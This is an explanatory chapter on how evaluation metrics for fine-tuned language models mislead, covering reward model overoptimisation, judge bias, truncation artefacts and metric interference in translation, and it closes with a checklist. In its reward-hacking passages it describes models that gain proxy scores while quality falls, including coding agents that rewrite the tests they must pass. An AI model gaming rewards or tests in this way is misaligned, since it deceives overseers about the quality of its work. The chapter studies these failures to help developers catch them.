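A lower score can come from a change in format that has little to do with the ability being measured. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of Hong Kong law questions fell from 89.29 to 77.38 per cent, or ten fewer correct answers out of 84. The model was told to give only the letter of the right option, and the scoring program looked for that letter at the start of the response. After DPO on pairs that favoured longer responses and were not labelled using the benchmark, 29 of the 84 answers began with something else. That is more than enough to explain the fall, so the model's legal knowledge may not have declined. It had become worse at following the instruction, though, which would be a fault in some applications.

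Text-overlap metrics have a related weakness in that they give lower scores to good responses that use different words from the reference. This could explain the few translation results in which chrF fell and a learned metric rose. It is a poor explanation for the large falls in translation into English, where the learned metric fell as well.

A small fall may also be due to chance. If scores vary between responses with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 0.9 for an average over 500 prompts and about 1.3 for the difference between two independent averages. A one-point fall would then be weak evidence of any change. Comparing the two models on the same prompts usually reduces this error, because some prompts are harder than others for both models.

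### When the score rises but quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the textbook demonstration described earlier, in which a proxy reward model's score kept rising after a larger model's score had started to fall. The larger "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and test proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model's responses against each proxy with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

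Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

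$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the one in DPO). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at best-of-19, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about best-of-8,100.

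Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in the gold score is then the proxy's gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

In the earlier example with a noisy judge, the two variances were equal, so half of the apparent gain was real. The real fraction is never negative, so independent error can shrink an improvement but cannot turn it into a decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike the ones the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

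Researchers now usually use the broader term "reward hacking" for this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training that moves probability toward responses with a higher proxy score but lower true quality. The paper's examples range from long-winded or flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

### Citations that don't support the answer

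*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same LLM judges to choose its training data and to score the trained models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to answer questions about European financial regulation. To select the training data, three judges scored answers from two larger models for accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality. The researchers kept 359 pairs on which all three judges agreed and at least one had a strong preference, then inserted errors into the rejected answers, such as references to the wrong law.

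The same judges scored the trained models on 100 new questions. The researchers also calculated citation F1, which compares the laws and articles cited in an answer with those in the regulator's official answer. It penalises missing and extra citations.

| Model | Judges' score (1–5) | Win rate over the starting model | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.959 | – | 0.245 | – |
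| SFT | 2.281 | 68% | 0.181 | 5.11 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.59 |

Of all the methods tested, SFT got the best score from the judges and the worst citation F1. Its answers were longer than those of the other trained models and contained about three times as many citations as DPO's. The judges raised their rating for citation quality by 0.42 points, but Rakhmasari and colleagues report that most of the extra citations were unsupported.

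Citation F1 is not a perfect test either, because it counts a relevant citation as wrong if the official answer doesn't include it. But the judges' scores also contained two warning signs that a developer looking only at the overall score would have missed. The judges' accuracy rating rose by only 0.02 points after SFT, and two of the three judges agreed about citation quality hardly more often than chance.

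### Gains that disappeared on a second measurement

Sometimes a metric appears to rise because of how researchers ran the test. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small models to check their work and admit uncertainty. A draft reported two large gains for Qwen3-0.6B, but both disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the measurements before publication.

The first was a gain of 15.3 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The original test had cut off every response at 512 tokens.

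| Output limit | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 |

Doubling the limit more than doubled the original model's score but barely changed the trained model's. The short limit had therefore been lowering the original model's score, and the training appeared to help only because it reduced this effect.

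The second was a gain of 33.9 points on a test of how well a model recognises its own uncertainty, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The judge received different instructions for the trained and original models, and those for the trained model led it to treat cautious phrases as evidence of good judgement. With identical instructions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original scored 12.39.

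The corrected results are better evidence that the gains were false than that the model got worse. A difference of 0.32 out of 25 is tiny, and 8 points on HumanEval is only 13 problems. But Sadasivan did find other signs of harm. When told that its first answer was wrong, the trained model corrected itself 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent before training. It had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider" without getting better at reconsidering. The judge graded the result but had not selected the training data.

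### A diagnostic that failed along with the reward

Developers can't catch reward hacking by tracking a second metric if both metrics depend on the same features. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their deliberately poor reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, but not on whether the answer was right.

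The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the model stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from only about 35 responses.

Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to measure how much a response merely looked like legal writing. It used the same three features as the reward, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. As the responses grew longer, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, too close to its maximum of 1 to distinguish one response from another. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible format, but not whether the cases existed or supported the answer. The researchers extracted 12 case names from the trained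 model's responses to a smaller test set, and all 12 passed.

Some of the collapse may be an artefact of the test. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the model was instructed to give its answer at the end, so longer responses could be cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate this truncation from a learned habit of not answering. Testing the same model with a higher limit would show how much of the fall was due to it.

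### Using related metrics for training and evaluation

Machine translation developers often build a system with one metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a closely related one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this metric interference. They used each of three learned metrics to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and fine-tuned a separate 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each set. The table gives results for translation from English into Chinese.

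| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

On each learned metric, the model trained on the examples selected by that metric scored best. But all three selections also beat random selection on every metric in the table, including BLEU, which was not used to choose the data. The metrics therefore seem reliable for judging whether filtering helped, but they are much less reliable for judging which filter was best.

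Interference was stronger when a metric chose the final translation. Pombal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model generate 20 candidates for each sentence, then picked the one with the highest average metric score when compared with the others. When they used COMET to choose, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. The score on CometKiwi, a metric related to COMET, also rose. If both metrics shared the same errors, their agreement would have falsely reassured a developer who used CometKiwi as an independent check.

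LLM judges had the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose translations from Chinese into English, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET and chrF both fell.

Switching to a very different metric may mean using a worse measure of quality. Pombal and colleagues measured how well several metrics agreed with human rankings of translation systems, in comparisons that included a system that had used COMET to choose its output. COMET's agreement was 0.828, where 1 is perfect. Three other learned metrics agreed slightly less well, and agreement for chrF, which had played no part in choosing the translations, was 0.596. The researchers' correction, which uses other metrics' scores to predict what COMET would have given, matched COMET overall and was slightly better at comparing strong systems.

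Human ratings can settle some of these disagreements. In the WMT 2024 translation competition, the system that had used COMET to choose its output came first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. When the next year's organisers released automatic rankings early, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that these might favour systems that used metrics to choose among candidate translations. The final results, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), show that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but that people rated it considerably below the best systems.

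The automatic rankings overstated Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality, but it was still the strongest entry in the category that limited which models and data developers could use.

### Does it help if the metric is hard to raise?

A rise seems more trustworthy when the metric is hard to raise. If simple tricks such as writing longer answers don't raise the score, a model that scores higher has probably improved. But a metric can also be hard to raise because it is noisy or barely responds to quality.

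Suppose 30 per cent of training runs really improve the model. The next table uses invented chances of a rise to compare three metrics.

| Metric | Chance of a rise if the model improved | Chance of a rise if it didn't | Chance that a rise reflects real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to raise | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Hard to raise without improving | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| Hard to raise at all | 6% | 5% | 34% |

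A rise in a metric is good evidence that the model has improved if only real improvement can easily raise that metric. It is slightly weaker evidence if almost nothing raises the metric. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a rise is when the model has improved than when it hasn't, and failed attempts to raise the metric don't measure that.

Gao and colleagues' formula for random error shows that a metric that is harder to raise can also be less credible. Suppose the metric's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 2, best-of-8 raises the score by about 3.2 points, and 80 per cent of that gain is improvement in true quality. If the candidates are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score rises by only 1.6 points, and 20 per cent of the gain is improvement in true quality.

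In the translation experiment, for example, Pombal and colleagues used chrF to choose among candidates. The chrF score barely rose, from 43.23 to 43.45, and seven of the other eight metrics got slightly worse, so the rise was no sign of better translations.

Developers are also tempted to keep trying when a metric is hard to raise. If they do 20 independent runs, none of which improves the model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a rise by luck, the chance that at least one will show a rise is 64 per cent. A stronger optimiser may raise the metric where these runs failed, but it may do so by making the model's responses less like those on which anyone has tested the metric.

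A rise in the metric is most trustworthy when developers have already tried to game the metric with strong methods and know from human ratings that real improvements raise it. If they know only that the metric is hard to raise, the rise is only slightly more trustworthy.

### Checks before drawing a conclusion

Most of these mistakes are easy to catch, except those that need human ratings. The checks work best together because each one misses some errors.

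| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare the labelling metric's held-out score before and after training | Assuming that a lower loss or a wider DPO margin means higher-scoring responses |
| Run best-of-n on the starting model with the same metric | Concluding that the metric is hard to raise when the training was weak |
| Use a metric of a different kind | Mistaking errors shared by related metrics for improvement |
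| Collect human ratings of a sample | Trusting a result that several automatic metrics get wrong in the same way |
| Match response lengths, and give both models the same, sufficiently high output limit | Mistaking longer or truncated answers for a change in ability |
| Get fresh judgments on new prompts, with identical instructions for both models | Counting lucky scores or a biased judging setup as a gain |
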